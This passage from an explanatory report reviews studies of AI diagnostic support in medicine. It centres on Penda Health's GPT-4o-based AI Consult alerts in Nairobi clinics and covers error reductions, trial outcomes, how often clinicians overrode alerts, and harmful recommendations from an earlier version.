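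Agreement with the AI does not prove that it influenced the physician either. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians questioned simulated patients while a system generated diagnoses in the background. When the system displayed a wrong diagnosis, physicians gave that diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the wrong diagnosis was hidden, they still gave it in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference was not statistically significant. Without the hidden condition, all 29 errors would have looked like over-reliance on the AI. Much of that apparent over-reliance may instead come from findings that mislead both physicians and models.

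### Who was right when they differed

Finding out whether physicians are right to depart from an AI recommendation requires judging both the recommendation and the physician's decision. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, did this retrospectively for 461 visits to a virtual urgent care clinic run with Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital group. The AI system combined several machine-learning models trained on health records with rules based on guidelines; it was not an LLM.

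Patients answered about 25 questions in a structured chat. The system then suggested diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals, and a physician saw the patient by video. The physician's final decisions matched the system's suggestions on every point in 262 of 461 visits (57%).

Experienced physicians rated both sets of decisions. Across all 461 visits, they rated the two equally in 68%, the AI's higher in 21% and the physician's higher in 11%. They judged 2.8% of the AI's recommendations and 4.6% of the physicians' decisions potentially harmful. The AI's biggest advantage was in urinary complaints, where its recommendations were rated higher in 41% of visits and the physician's in 9%.

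The AI was better at following guidelines and noticing red flags, while physicians adapted better to new information that emerged during the video call. For example, a patient might tell the physician about a symptom that the questionnaire had missed. The AI could not take this into account because it had made its recommendation before the call.

By these ratings, the physicians did more harm than good when they departed from the AI's recommendations, as in several of the vignette trials. But the physicians had to scroll down to see the recommendations, and nobody recorded whether they did, so some of the apparent overrides may have come from physicians who never saw the advice. The raters also knew which decisions were the AI's, and they included employees of K Health, which makes the system and sponsored the study. The system withheld its recommendations in 133 other visits because its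 confidence was too low, so the comparison covers only cases that suited it.

### A system that reviews every visit

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses an LLM to check clinicians' decisions after they have made them. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of medical education and a year's internship and see patients on their own. Its tool, AI Consult, is part of the electronic record. When an officer finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends GPT-4o everything written so far. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

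- Green means no concerns, and the officer sees only a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore.
- Red means a serious concern. A message appears, and the officer has to acknowledge it before continuing, but can leave the decision unchanged.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians in each clinic access to AI Consult. For the others, the model ran without showing its alerts, so the researchers could count how many those clinicians would have received. A panel of 108 physicians then used the notes to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had access to the tool.

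The paper reports relative reductions in errors and the number of visits needed to prevent one error. Together these give approximate error rates for the main study period.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
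| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) |

These reductions are meaningful, but the panel still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with AI Consult. The raters also often disagreed about whether a visit contained a diagnostic error, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of only 0.23, compared with 0.66 for graders in the 2024 diagnosis trial.

The panel could judge only what clinicians had written down, and AI Consult prompted them to write more. By the end of the study, notes by clinicians who had it averaged about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those who didn't. A clinician who had always asked about allergies but only then started recording the answers would appear to have improved. This may explain part of the large reduction in history-taking errors. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

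### Unresolved alerts and coaching

In the first weeks, clinicians often left serious alerts unresolved. The model's last assessment of at least one section was red in 35% to 40% of visits in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts were doing little better than those who could not. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound.

It then started coaching clinicians. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits, and trainers discussed real cases in which an alert had improved care. Managers showed each clinician their rate of unresolved alerts and how it compared with their peers'. They also asked clinicians to write notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient had collected the medicine.

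The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among those without it. The apparent reduction in errors also grew. In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 6% fewer diagnostic errors and 4% fewer treatment errors than the others, but neither difference was statistically clear. In the main period, they made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

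Coaching does not explain all of the improvement, because Penda also fixed technical problems around the time the coaching began. In the first month, slow software had delayed many responses, and red alerts had not always appeared. Judging clinicians by their unresolved alerts was also risky, because they could clear an alert by editing the note without changing the patient's care. The panel's ratings improved too, which is some reassurance, but they were based on the same notes.

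Clinicians with AI Consult also made fewer of the mistakes that trigger alerts over time. The share of their visits in which a first assessment was red fell from 45% to 35%, while the other group's stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning. Clinicians may have learned to treat patients better, or some of what they learned may have been which details in a note make a red assessment less likely.

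### A randomised trial with patient outcomes

In the rollout study, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult said a week later that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. Chance could explain the difference, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a larger test of patient outcomes in the same network, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. *Nature Medicine* published the trial on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

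The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

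The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, which is a reason for caution. Patients were spread unevenly between the groups, with one large clinic contributing 1,088 to the AI Consult group and 401 to the control group. If failures were more common at such clinics, the raw percentages would make the tool look worse than it was. The researchers estimate that the tool's effect was between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

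The panel's ratings of 2,000 sets of notes were more favourable. Officers with AI Consult had 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for the appropriateness of their diagnosis, and similar odds for their treatment plan. But the software let officers copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so better notes may not reflect better reasoning. Measures of specific actions showed no such improvement, with officers in the two groups about equally likely to use antibiotics correctly, start treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure or refer malnourished children.

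Several features of the setting may have hidden a benefit. About 60% of patients had a fever or infection, and many infections clear up whatever the clinician does. Penda already audited its clinicians' work regularly. The trial began four days after the earlier rollout ended, so many officers in the control group had probably used AI Consult before. If they had learned from it, the difference between the groups would have been smaller.

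Independent reviewers attributed none of the trial's 33 hospitalisations and deaths to the tool. However, the researchers cite calculations that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in events this rare.

### Whether officers were right to ignore alerts

In the trial, a panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The published counts show how officers responded to the alerts, including overrides, and whether the panel thought their decisions were justified.

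| Officer's response to the advice | Alerts | Panel found the response justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow | 232 | 18 (8%) |

The panel judged that officers seldom had a good reason for ignoring an alert. As with CORA's dermatologists, rejecting good advice was a bigger problem than accepting bad advice. The panel may have been somewhat harsh, because an officer could have examined a child again without recording it, or known that the family could not afford a recommended test. Still, such reasons would have to be very common to explain why the panel found so few of the partial or complete rejections justified. In this trial, unlike the rollout, nobody added incentives to follow the alerts.

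*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) shows the opposite risk in an earlier version of Penda's tool, which gave advice only on request. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). Of these recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes. In 118 records, the clinician's first notes contained a risk to the patient that the final notes did not. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of all records, so they were not accepting everything, but they did not reliably filter out the harmful advice.

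Penda's own quality team had earlier audited 100 outputs from that version and found none unsafe. If 7.8% were harmful, the chance of finding none in 100 would be about 1 in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers must therefore have applied different standards or seen different kinds of cases. An organisation that checks its own tool should have outsiders review some of the same outputs.

### Asking for an opinion or waiting for an alert

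With the earlier version, clinicians had to click a button and choose what they wanted feedback on. They used it in about 60% of visits. The weakness of any such system is that physicians must realise they need help. In the cholesterol embolism case, a physician who is sure that heparin has caused internal bleeding has no reason to ask. Physicians who do ask must also decide what to tell the model and then assess its whole answer, including diagnoses they had not considered.

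An alert can reach a clinician who has no doubts. It also gives the clinician less to check, because it concerns one decision already in the record. In an example from Korom and colleagues, a red alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic. The clinician only had to judge whether the patient needed the drug. Another alert flagged missing vital signs, which a clinician can confirm at a glance.

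The timing and number of alerts matter. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to reverse. Early versions also raised red alerts for real but minor gaps in the history, and clinicians who see too many alerts can learn to dismiss them all. Responding to alerts also takes time. In the rollout, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, though in the later trial the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

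Each alert includes the model's reason, but neither Penda study compared alerts with and without reasons. It is therefore unknown whether the reasons helped officers decide which alerts to follow.

A visit without an alert is harder to interpret. Korom and colleagues compared the model's final colour for the diagnosis with the panel's ratings. The panel found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits that ended on red, 35% of those that ended on yellow and 21% of those that ended on green. The colours were therefore informative, but green did not rule out an error. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour.

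Red was also the least common final colour. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that about a sixth of the diagnostic errors occurred in visits that ended on red and more than a quarter in visits that ended on green. Some of the errors in green visits may be rating mistakes, given how often the panel disagreed. The calculation also leaves out errors that clinicians corrected after an alert. Even so, a clinician who rechecked a diagnosis only when interrupted would miss many errors.

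The model also depends on what the clinician has found and recorded. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch a heart defect she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed the defect. GPT-4o could not have heard the murmur, so she still had to listen to the child's chest. Because the model is given the officer's diagnosis along with the notes, it might also be biased towards a wrong one, as GPT-4o was when given physicians' answers in the experiments by Lopez and colleagues. Neither Penda study tested for this.

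Staff filed seven safety reports about patients in the AI Consult group during the rollout. In three, the tool's warnings would probably have prevented or reduced harm if the clinician had seen and followed them. One of these patients was an infant with low oxygen who died in the first month of the rollout, when alerts did not always appear. In another three, the tool offered no safer alternative. One of those patients, in her first trimester, received a drug that is unsafe at that stage of pregnancy, a mistake that only the clinician's own check could have caught.
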